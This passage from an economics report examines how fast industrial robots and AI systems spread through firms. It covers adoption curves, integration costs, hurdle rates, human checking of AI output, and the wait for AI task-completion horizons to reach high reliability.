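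Denmark's 31% is harder to compare with the rest. It counts firms, including those that customs records show importing a robot. Humlum describes it as the adoption rate almost 30 years after robots arrived, counting from about 1990. Counting from Unimate would nearly double that time. The 1990 start date makes sense for a study of when Danish firms could have used modern robots, but it leaves out three decades in which factories elsewhere were already using robots.

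Long-run trends are hard to measure because surveys have covered different industries. In 1988, 7.7% of plants in five American manufacturing industries used pick-and-place robots, which move parts from one position to another, according to a Census Bureau survey cited by Deng and colleagues. The 2018 figure of 9.8% covers all of manufacturing, so the small difference between the two doesn't show that robot use barely grew in thirty years.

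### When might half of German plants use robots?

One source gives Germany's adoption rate as 5.16% in 2014 and 8.22% in 2018, so we can fit a logistic curve using the same method as for the parcel sorter. With a ceiling K of 100%, ln(P / (K − P)) rose from −2.911 to −2.413, an increase of 0.498 in four years, so b is 0.498/4, or about 0.125 a year.

At that rate, the logarithm would reach zero, meaning half of German manufacturing plants use robots, after another 2.413/0.125, or about 19, years. That would be around 2037, roughly 75 years after Unimate. Going from 10% to 90% of plants would take about 35 years.

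The result depends on the ceiling, which the two points can't reveal. The table repeats the calculation with lower ceilings.

| Ceiling | Half of the ceiling reached | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Share of plants in 2026 | Share of plants in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 | 35 | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 2030 | 33 | 18% | 33% |
| 30% | about 2025 | 29 | 17% | 25% |

If the ceiling is 30%, robot adoption has already passed the halfway point, and half of all plants will never use robots. But the three curves differ by only three percentage points in 2026. Survey results vary enough that even a new German survey this year might not show which curve is right, though the difference would be obvious by 2035.

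A two-point fit is very weak evidence even if the ceiling is known. A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling has two unknowns, a and b, so it can fit any two points with rising adoption exactly, and the fit can't test whether the curve has the right shape. Four years is also short for a process that takes decades, and a strong economy or a temporary rush of investment could have made adoption look faster than its long-run pace.

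The 2014 rate is also less reliable than the 2018 one because plants reported it retrospectively. In 2019, Deng and colleagues asked them how many robots they had used in each of the previous five years. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, an economics website, the 2014 rate comes from a subsample of plants that could report their robot use for the whole period. Among the 2018 users with a known figure for 2014, about 63% already had robots in 2014. Multiplying the 2018 rate of 8.22% by that share gives the 2014 rate of 5.16%.

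This method misses plants that used robots in 2014 and closed before the survey. It also relies on people's memories. Respondents for 184 plants in the sample said the plant had adopted robots after 2014. For 77 of these plants, they gave 2018 as the starting year, compared with 33 for 2017. Adoption may really have jumped in 2018, or some respondents may have chosen that year because they knew the plant had robots recently but not when it first got them.

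Small errors in the 2014 rate change the forecast considerably. With a ceiling of 100%, a 2014 rate of 4.5% makes the halfway date earlier, at 2033, and a rate of 6% delays it to about 2046.

American data give a similar speed. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 9.8% to 11.1% between 2018 and 2019 implies a b of about 0.14 and a halfway date of 2034 for the larger plants that the Census Bureau surveys. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the American estimate uses two points only a year apart, so it is even more exposed to survey error than the German one.

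A ceiling of 100% seems too high for robots of the kind in use in 2018. Leigh and colleagues note that drug makers have little use for robots before the packaging stage, because they rarely handle separate solid objects until then. Robots were also still unsuited to many tasks in making food and clothing. Plants that made small batches were less likely to have robots, perhaps because they could not afford them or because the robots could not do the work.

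But a 30% ceiling may be too low. Danish firms had already passed that level, and in Humlum's model, which reproduces the S-curve in the Danish data, every manufacturing firm eventually adopts robots. The ceiling can also rise as robots improve and become cheaper. In one price series cited by Leigh and colleagues, a robot that cost more than $130,000 in 1995 cost under $30,000 by the end of the 2010s. Some newer robots can work next to people without a cage, which makes them easier to fit into a small workshop.

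The share of German plants that will eventually use robots is therefore more plausibly between 30% and 100% than at either extreme. Adoption would then reach half of that share between about 2025 and 2037, though error in the 2014 rate makes the real range wider. On any of these curves, adoption reaches the halfway point at least sixty years after robots were first used in a factory.

### How many robots are there now?

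Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000, or 59% of the total. The United States came second with almost 38,500, and Japan third with about 36,200, 19% fewer than the year before.

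IFR expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Installations would grow about 7% a year after 2026, much slower than the 47% growth in robot density that Tani measured in the 1970s and 1980s. IFR is an industry association with an interest in optimistic forecasts, though its count of past installations draws on reports from robot makers.

These totals can't show how many factories use robots. Some new robots replace old ones. A 9% rise on the 4.66 million robots in use in 2024 is about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 of the robots installed in 2025 just offset others that had dropped out of the count. Many of the rest probably went to plants that already had robots, as in Germany between 2014 and 2018.

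Robot density adjusts for the size of a country's manufacturing workforce, so its accuracy depends on the count of workers. Müller gave China's density in 2024 as 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, third in the world after South Korea and Singapore. In April 2026, IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas* put it at 166, which ranked 22nd, after the IFR had switched to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics.

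China's reported robot density changed from 567 to 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers almost entirely because the new figure counts more workers. China had about 2 million robots in 2024, so a density of 567 implies about 36 million manufacturing workers, and a density of 166 implies about 122 million. Amelia Michael had already argued in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* that the old figure left out many workers, and had estimated the true density at 167.

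The correction moved China from well above North America, which had 204 robots per 10,000 workers in the IFR's April figures, to below it. The old figure also put China ahead of Germany's density of 449, a level China would now take a little over six years to reach if its density keeps growing by 17% a year.

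## What does it cost to put a machine to work, and why do firms wait?

A robot arm usually accounts for a third or less of what a factory spends to put it to work. The rest is integration cost, which is everything a firm spends beyond the purchase price to make a machine work in a particular workplace. AI systems have integration costs too. Firms that would profit from a machine may still wait because they demand a high return, expect a better version soon or fear the disruption of reorganising their work.

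### What goes into a robot cell?

Before a newly delivered robot arm can do useful work, it needs a gripper, welding torch or other tool, and fixtures that hold each part in the same position every time. The factory also has to put up fences or light curtains to keep people out of the arm's reach. Engineers then program the arm, connect it to other machines and test everything together, a stage they call commissioning. The finished installation is called a robot cell.

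Soska (2010), in *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems*, provides nine worksheets for pricing a cell. Their main items are:

| Part of the budget | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Robot | Arm, wrist, power unit, controller, hand-held programming unit |
| Controls | Software for the task, connections to other machines |
| Accessories | Gripper or other tool, calibration fixture, track for moving the robot |
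| Safety | Fencing, light curtains, interlocks |
| Supplier services | Engineering, project management, programming, commissioning |
| Installation | Foundations, air and electricity, moving existing equipment, debugging |
| Training and documentation | Courses for operators, programmers and repair staff, manuals, drawings |
| Other | Spare parts, freight, tax, a reserve for overruns |

Geary Soska, a robotics specialist, advised buyers to price every item before asking for approval, because managers rarely grant more money later. Some suppliers quoted a low price for the robot and listed essential parts, in some cases even its wrist, as optional extras.

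Soska estimates that an $80,000 robot might need another $200,000 of spending before it works in production. If the robot saves $40,000 a year, the firm would need seven years to recover the full $280,000, compared with two years for the price of the robot alone.

Other rules of thumb give different ratios. Humlum's study of Danish firms uses the IFR's, in which machinery makes up a third of the total cost. *Time and Money*, an Engineering.com article, quotes a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman who put the cost of integration at four to six times the price of a small robot arm.

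| Source of the estimate | Robot | Whole cell | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR rule used by Humlum | – | – | 33% |
| Soska, typical case | $80,000 | $280,000 | 29% |
| Soska, aerospace company | $100,000 | $400,000 | 25% |
| Yaskawa Motoman, in *Time and Money* | $20,000–25,000 | $100,000–175,000 | 14–20% |

These estimates come from people in the industry rather than from a survey of company accounts, and they cover different robots. A small arm probably needs about as much programming and safety guarding as a larger one, so the arm itself is a smaller share of the total cost.

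When robot arms get cheaper, the cost of a cell therefore falls by a much smaller percentage. If everything else in a cell costs $200,000, the fall in robot prices described earlier, from about $130,000 to $30,000, cuts the total from $330,000 to $230,000, or by about 30%.

Suppliers can save buyers some of the engineering by designing a cell once and selling it many times. *Time and Money* gives prices of $60,000 for a basic ready-made welding cell and about $150,000 for a more complete one. The more complete cell costs close to what a custom one would, but the buyer can start production in days instead of weeks. Ready-made cells suit common tasks such as arc welding, so a factory with an unusual product still has to pay for its own design.

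Variation in the work also raises the cost. Robots work best when parts always arrive in the same position, and Soska had seen many companies add so much sensing and software to cope with variation that the robot cell never repaid its cost. Soska advised leaving such jobs to people.

### When is a robot worth the cost?

Humlum built a model in which each firm compares the profit it would gain from robots with a sunk cost, meaning money it can't get back if it changes its mind. A firm adopts robots in a given year if

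β × (V₁ − V₀) > c + ε

V₁ is the firm's expected value from next year onwards with robots, and V₀ is the same value without them. Humlum sets β, which converts next year's money into this year's, at 0.96. The cost on the right consists of c, which is the same for every firm and changes over time, and ε, which differs between firms and can be negative.

Large firms gain more from robots than small firms do but face the same cost, so they tend to adopt first. Suppose robots cost $1.8 million and are worth 15% of one year's sales to any firm. A firm with sales of $20 million gains $3 million, so it adopts. A firm with sales of $5 million would gain only $750,000, so it waits until the cost falls below that. Because there are few very large firms and many mid-sized ones, a steadily falling cost produces slow adoption at first and then much faster adoption, which is the first half of an S-curve.

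Humlum matched 454 firms that adopted robots with similar firms in the same industries that had not. Over the four years after adoption, the adopters' sales rose by about 20% relative to the other firms', while their wage bill for production workers fell by about 20%. Their wage bill for engineers, technicians and researchers rose by about 30%, so part of the saving on production wages went to the technical staff who kept the robots running.

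According to the model, the average sunk cost that adopters paid fell from 117% of their annual sales in 1990 to 10% in 2018. The part of the cost common to all firms was still about a year's sales in 2018. Adopters paid much less because firms tend to adopt when their own cost is unusually low, which may happen when they are building a new production line anyway.

About 70% of Danish firms that adopted robots bought them in just one year, and on average a firm's biggest year accounted for 90% of its robot spending. Humlum therefore treats adoption as a single decision. A factory has to pay for much of the engineering before the first robot does any work, which gives it a reason to buy everything at once.

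Humlum inferred the cost estimates from how slowly firms adopted robots, so the estimates can't independently explain why adoption was slow. Humlum tried many possible paths for the common cost and kept the one that brought simulated adoption closest to the Danish record. If managers had ignored robots out of habit, or if robots had been unable to handle many firms' products, either would have appeared in the model as a high cost.

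Customs records, which provide a partial check on the model, show that Danish adopters spent about $600,000 each on robot machinery. If machinery is a third of the total, the whole investment was about $1.8 million, or 13% of an average adopter's annual sales. The model's figure for 2015 was 25%. Humlum concludes that costs other than machinery, including the trouble of reorganising production, held back adoption.

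The size of that gap depends on the one-third rule. If integration costs four to six times as much as the robot, as Yaskawa Motoman's director estimated, the investment would be $3.0 to $4.2 million, or 22 to 30% of sales, and there would be no gap. That ratio may be too high for firms spending $600,000 on robots, since they can spread the engineering over several of them. The gap also depends on the year. By 2018 the model's estimate had dropped to 10% of sales, below the 13% from customs data. The check confirms that integration costs are large, but it can't show how much of the delay they caused.

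### Integrators

Most robot projects involve an integrator, a firm that designs and installs automation systems for other firms. *Time and Money* advises buyers to look for an integrator that has already built a similar cell, since most integrators have an application they know best. It also describes projects that stall while the buyer waits for a quote or an answer from a distributor.

Areas with integrators have more robots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for "robot hubs", American urban areas whose factories use robots more than their mix of industries would predict. An area counted as a hub if it was in the top quarter on this measure and had at least 20 plants in the data. Areas with at least one integrator were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be hubs, and the difference held up when the researchers accounted for education, union membership, the share of production workers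 and the area's history as a manufacturing centre.

The data cover only 2018, so they can't show whether the integrators or the robots came first. A nearby integrator may make robots cheaper to install and repair, but integrators also have good reason to open offices where factories already buy robots. If integrators do speed up adoption, the supply of experienced engineers could limit how fast robots spread, even when robot arms are cheap and plentiful.

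### How high a return do firms demand?

A firm that knows what a cell will cost and save still has to decide whether the return meets its hurdle rate, the minimum yearly return it will accept. Mansfield found that Japanese firms in the 1980s often invested in robots that returned 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. Using the Japanese firms' data, Mansfield estimated that they would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied American hurdle rates.

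Suppose Soska's $280,000 cell saves a factory $70,000 a year after running costs. It pays for itself in four years and returns 25% a year, so a firm with a 20% hurdle rate buys it and a firm with a 30% hurdle rate doesn't. If the cell lasts ten years and is then worthless, the return falls to about 21%, and both firms still make the same decisions.

| | Total cost | Yearly return | Passes 20%? | Passes 30%? |
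|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell as priced | $280,000 | 25% | Yes | No |
| Arm at half price | $240,000 | 29% | Yes | No |
| Integration at half price | $180,000 | 39% | Yes | Yes |

Halving the price of the arm doesn't change either firm's decision, but halving the integration cost persuades the stricter firm to buy.

A difference in hurdle rates can add years to the deployment lag. Two firms with identical factories and the same information could adopt the same robot a decade apart if one requires a 20% return and the other requires 30%. If wages rise by 3% a year and the robot cell's cost stays the same, its return takes almost 14 years to climb from 20% to 30%. If the cost also falls by 3% a year, the climb takes about 7 years.

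Economists disagreed about why American firms demanded such high returns. Mansfield cites one view that the firms exaggerated their cost of capital, and another that capital really was more expensive in the United States. Firms may also have set high hurdle rates to allow for projects that go wrong. Soska reports that many complex robot projects ran far over budget or never worked. If one project in five never works, a firm that approves only projects promising a 30% return will earn 24% on average.

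### Does software avoid these costs?

Someone has to fit software to a firm's work, even though it needs no fences or foundations. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated when doing so would pay for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that a vision system might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost with the workers' pay over five years.

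Only 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to work that a firm could automate for less than it would pay people to do it. These tasks made up 1.6% of all pay in American non-farm businesses, so the part worth automating was about 0.4% of that total.

Engineering was the main obstacle. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, excluding data and computing. The total over five years is about $2.9 million, with future costs discounted at 5% a year.

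Their example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. A vision system that took over this task would save about $14,400 a year, or $65,000 over five years, discounted the same way. The bakery would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering cost. Economists call this break-even size the minimum viable scale. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article by members of the research team, reports that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

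The engineering costs are the weakest part of the estimate. Svanberg and colleagues took them from one case study of a six-month project to build a system for forecasting data over time, and applied them to every vision task. But the result is not very sensitive to this choice. Cutting engineering costs by four-fifths, or making a similarly generous change to any other single cost assumption, raised the share worth automating to 33% at most.

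General models can cut several of these costs. A model that already recognises mouldy fruit needs little or no extra training to inspect a bakery's ingredients. Svanberg and colleagues modelled such cases as a "bare-bones" system with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, which costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year afterwards. With those costs, the share worth automating rose to 49%.

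Even then, the bakery would need about 55 bakers to break even. More than three-quarters of the bare-bones cost is yearly upkeep, so a better model helps small firms much more if it also reduces the work of maintaining the system. These estimates date from before 2024 and probably overstate what a simple project costs now, but they still show why a free and capable model can be too expensive to use for a task that takes one person a few hours a week.

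Small firms could share the cost by buying the system as a service. The bakery would save money with any subscription that cost less than $14,400 a year and needed no staff time. Brookings reports that if suppliers sold vision systems to whole industries at competitive prices, automation could pay for itself in up to 88% of vision work, measured by wages, close to four times the share if firms built their own. A supplier would first have to find and set up thousands of small customers, which Svanberg and colleagues expect to slow the process.

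### Paying for the last few per cent

The 2024 study modeled only the complete replacement of workers on a task. In the model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), firms choose how accurate a system to buy and keep people for whatever it can't handle. Under this model, work accounting for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating at the level of single firms, and most of the saving came from automating part of a task. The 11% doesn't show a decline from the 2024 study's 23%, because the two studies model the firm's decision differently.

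Partial automation is often cheapest because the cost of accuracy rises steeply. In Svanberg and colleagues' formula, the number of training examples a system needs is proportional to its error rate raised to the power −1/0.12. Halving the error rate therefore takes 2^(1/0.12), or about 320, times as many examples, whether the starting point is 10% or 1%. The labour saved grows much more slowly, so at some point a firm does better to stop improving the system and pay people to handle the remaining cases.

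Li and colleagues argue that many tasks will stay partly automated permanently. Their model treats each task as a set of classification decisions, such as whether a part is cracked, and they have applied it only to vision. If their argument also holds for other work, full automation will remain much less common than AI adoption, even in the long run. The argument is weaker where one supplier can improve a model for many users, who then share the cost of the extra accuracy. In their results, firms that buy a shared system usually automate most of the task.

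### Old systems and scattered information

Language models are cheap to try, but a firm's existing systems can make them expensive to use in production. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. It focuses on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task themselves.

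Of the 12 companies, seven used AI only as an assistant in production. Four gave agents specific tasks, such as reviewing code or writing documentation, and one had several agents working together. Four of the 12 had built or tested more advanced systems than they were willing to put into production.

Much of the difficulty was that the agents lacked information. The companies kept their code, requirements, design documents and regulations in separate places, and some used their own programming languages or hardware, which rarely appeared in a general model's training data. Because of confidentiality rules, some companies ran smaller models on their own computers instead of the more capable large models available online.

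At one company with its own programming languages and hardware, agents that reviewed code reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. The agents needed background information, so staff had to copy internal documents into a special database and update it as the code changed. The database is like a robot's fixtures, which also have to change when the product does.

The company with several agents working together ran its systems on a single cloud platform and had little old software. One case isn't enough to show that old systems cause the delay. The researchers also recruited people through professional networks, so the sample leans towards firms already interested in AI. Even these firms had trouble, and all five companies that had moved beyond assistants still relied on people to check the output. The cost of that checking depends on how reliable the system is.

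### Waiting for a better model

A firm may gain by waiting even when a machine would pay for itself today. In Humlum's formula, V₀ is the value of a firm that has no robots yet, so it includes the value of being able to buy them later at a lower price. In Humlum's simulation of a temporary robot tax, many firms postponed their purchases until the tax was due to expire.

As a rough rule, a firm should buy now if the yearly return exceeds the interest rate plus the rate at which the price is falling. The $280,000 robot cell returns 25% a year. If interest is 5% and cells get 6% cheaper each year, a return of 11% is enough, so the firm should buy. Suppose an AI system has the same cost and return but gets 22% cheaper each year, the rate at which Svanberg and colleagues assumed computing costs would fall. It would have to return 27%, so the firm should wait. But engineering makes up much of an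 AI system's cost and doesn't get cheaper that fast, which weakens the case for waiting.

AI models also improve, and a firm that installs one today may have to pay for integration again to use next year's. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying now, running a small pilot and deciding later, and waiting. The result depends heavily on how much of any future improvement an installed system can use.

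A hypothetical insurer can spend $120,000 to install an AI system that processes claims and saves $100,000 a year. Next year's AI would save either $100,000 or $300,000, with equal probability, and the insurer will know which before it has to decide whether to install it. A system installed now would get only 20% of the improvement. A $10,000 pilot would teach staff enough to raise the savings from a later installation by 20%. The table gives the expected profit over the two years, ignoring interest, and repeats the calculation with next year's savings $100,000 higher in both outcomes.

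| Choice | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Run a pilot, then decide | $110,000 | $230,000 |
| Wait, then decide | $90,000 | $180,000 |

Deploying now is profitable in both columns. With slower progress, it is also worth more than waiting, though slightly less than the pilot. Faster progress adds $90,000 to the value of waiting but only $20,000 to the value of deploying now, so the insurer has more reason to wait when AI is improving quickly.

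The ranking reverses if the insurer can easily swap in a new model. A system that gets all of the improvement is worth $180,000 with slower progress and $280,000 with faster progress, so deploying now is the best choice in both cases. Firms come closer to getting all of the improvement when they connect to a model through a standard interface and keep their data and checks separate from it.

Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, offers a theory but no data on what firms do. The theory leaves out competitors, who might take a firm's customers while it waits. It also has only two dates, but a better AI model is always on the way, and a firm that keeps waiting gives up the savings every year. The argument matters most for large custom projects. An employee who pays for a monthly chatbot subscription loses almost nothing if a better chatbot appears.

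Some indirect evidence suggests that firms do wait. In a 2026 study cited by Tewari, Gandhi and colleagues found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. They attribute the cut to uncertainty and the value of waiting. A firm might also invest less because it expects AI to shrink its market, so the cut alone doesn't show that firms were postponing AI projects.

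### The dip before the gain

New machines can lower output per worker while a firm learns to use them and reorganises its work. If output per worker later rises above its old level, a graph of it looks like the letter J. Factories followed the same J-curve when they adopted electric motors, and researchers have recently looked for it in individual firms and local economies.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were initially less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in the paper's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, or output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used.

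A second method, meant to separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to plants where having staff with AI skills could determine whether the plant adopted AI. McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical of firms that were well prepared for AI.

Plants using AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that their losses came from changing how they worked. Older plants had the largest losses. Many had dropped management practices that used to work well, such as careful tracking of production, and this accounts for roughly half of their lost productivity.

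Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same increase was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These comparisons leave out businesses that closed, so they overstate what a firm could expect when it adopted AI. The researchers also didn't know exactly what year each plant began using AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

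*Robot Adoption, Organizational Capital, and the Productivity Paradox* (Rodrigo, 2021) traced robot imports to 557 local economies in Brazil and found that productivity rose only about five years after the robots arrived. During those years, workers in firms affected by robots were 18 to 27% more likely to change occupation without leaving the firm, often moving from production to support work. Those who moved lost experience specific to their old jobs and had to build up experience in their new ones.

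Rodrigo's evidence on timing is more convincing than the estimated size of the gain. An extra $3 of robot imports per worker was associated with a 2.66% rise in productivity over ten years. Even in an area that produced only $10,000 per worker, that would be $266 a year, almost ninety times the spending on robots. More than two-thirds of Brazil's robots went to the car industry, and imports jumped when car factories opened or expanded, so the new factories probably produced much of the gain.

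A dip in output makes the investment harder to justify. If reorganising the line costs the factory $100,000 in lost output, the $280,000 cell costs $380,000 in total, and its return falls from 25% to 18%, below both hurdle rates. A new factory has no old routine to disrupt and can plan its layout around the machine, so it can profit from a cell that an established competitor would be right to refuse.

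## How reliable must a system be before it can work unchecked?

Firms that install a machine often keep people to check its work, as the software companies that used AI agents did. If checking takes almost as long as the work, the firm may save very little. It can stop checking once the system passes its reliability threshold, the success rate above which running it unchecked costs less than the alternatives.

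### When does unchecked work pay?

Suppose a machine saves a firm s in labour on every task, and each failure costs the firm L. If the machine succeeds with probability p, the average gain per task is

s − (1 − p) × L

The gain is positive only if p is greater than 1 − s/L.

For example, an office might save $2 on each invoice by using an AI system to process it. If a mistake costs $200 to find and fix, the system has to get more than 99% of invoices right to save money overall. If a mistake costs $20,000, because the money goes to the wrong company and is never recovered, the threshold is 99.99%.

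| Average cost of a failure | Success rate needed, if each task saves $2 |
|---|---|
| $5 | 60% |
| $20 | 90% |
| $200 | 99% |
| $2,000 | 99.9% |
| $20,000 | 99.99% |

L is the average cost of a mistake, so rare disasters can make up most of it. If 999 mistakes in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $1,100. The reliability threshold is then 99.8%, compared with 98% if every mistake cost $100.

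A firm can also lower the threshold by making failures cheaper. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, propose systems that let an AI agent work in an isolated copy of a firm's data and let staff undo its changes. If such a system cut the cost of a bad payment from $20,000 to $200, a 99% reliable agent would be good enough where the firm previously needed 99.99%. Ang, Huang and colleagues also argue that one memorable failure can put people off automation more than its likelihood warrants, so firms may demand more reliability than the formula implies.

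### What does checking cost?

Suppose a clerk earning $30 an hour takes five minutes to process an invoice, at a cost of $2.50, and the AI system costs 50 cents per invoice. That gives the $2 saving. If the clerk checks each invoice at a cost of c, catches every mistake and redoes the bad ones for $2.50, the gain per invoice is

s − c − (1 − p) × $2.50

The table compares this with unchecked use when a mistake that nobody catches costs $200.

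| Success rate | Unchecked | One-minute check | Four-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −$8.00 | $1.38 | −$0.13 |
| 99% | $0.00 | $1.48 | −$0.03 |
| 99.9% | $1.80 | $1.50 | $0.00 |

If a clerk takes five minutes to process an invoice, even a 95% reliable system is worth using when its work can be checked in one minute. When the check takes four minutes, the system saves only one minute per invoice, even if it never makes a mistake.

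The option of checking also raises the success rate a system needs before the office should use it unchecked. At 99.5%, unchecked use costs less than doing the work by hand, but adding a one-minute check costs even less. Unchecked use becomes the cheapest choice only above 1 − c/(L − $2.50), or about 99.75%. If the check took 15 seconds, that threshold would rise to 99.94%. Firms therefore have good reason to keep a person involved when checks are quick, even long after the system could profitably work alone.

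In practice, checkers miss some mistakes. If the clerk catches nine in ten, the gain from a one-minute check at 95% reliability falls from $1.38 to about 39 cents.

### How do errors add up?

Many tasks are chains of steps in which one bad step spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. With 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step needs to be 99.99% reliable.

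Detecting and correcting mistakes helps as much as making fewer of them. Suppose a system fails at 1% of its steps but detects 90% of those failures and retries the steps. Only about 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right rises from 37% to about 90%.

In a factory, a failed step can stop the line even if it spoils nothing else. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour with 99% reliability stops six times an hour. If a worker needs two minutes to clear each stoppage, each robot takes up 12 minutes of the worker's hour, so one worker can look after five robots at most. At 99.9%, a robot stops about once every 100 minutes, and the same worker could in principle look after 50. At 99.99%, it stops about once every 17 hours. These differences would be hard to see in a ten-minute demonstration.

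### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how AI reliability changes with task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

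p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The best public model had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and it later built harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on these harder tasks, more than three working days, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

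A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well.

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

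### How long is the wait from 50% to 99%?

A firm can't leave a system unchecked if it fails half the time and each failure is costly. To estimate when higher success rates will follow, we need to know how a model's failures depend on the length of the task. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed the simplest possibility, a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

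p = 0.5^(t/h)

A model with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Rearranging the formula gives the length of task that it completes with probability p:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

A model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length t = 0.32h, about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 50% horizon must therefore grow to about 3.1 times the length of a task before it can do that task with 80% reliability. That takes log₂(3.1), or 1.63, doublings, which is about 6 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The same calculation gives 22 months for 99% reliability and 34 months for 99.9%, and each further nine adds another year. Ord's own estimates for the three levels were longer, at about 1, 4 and 6 years, because horizons were then doubling every 7 months.

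These waits are the time between a model completing a given task half the time and a later model completing it at the higher rate. They are based on the assumption that horizons at every success rate double equally fast. Early data supported this for the two rates METR reports. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

### Do failures come at a constant rate?

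If failures came at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR's measurements give larger ratios. The GPT-5 figures come from a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, which links to METR's report on the model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
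| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | about 10 |

With a ratio of 10, the wait from 50% to 80% reliability doubles from 6 months to 12. Some of the apparent rise in the ratio may come from METR's method. Capable models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon became 9 hours and the 80% horizon just over 2 hours, a ratio of about 4. Correcting for errors in the human times gave a ratio of about 6. Both ratios are still higher than a constant failure rate predicts.

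Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the overall scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. Human results gave a k of 0.37.

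A failure rate that falls as a task goes on makes high reliability harder to reach. More of the failures come early, so a model with a given 50% horizon fails more often on short tasks than it would with a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's finding and abandoned the constant-rate model, putting k at about 0.6 for most AI models.

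Under Hamilton's formula, each wait is the constant-rate model's wait divided by k. The table uses k = 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Wait after 50%, constant failure rate | Wait after 50%, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 57 months |

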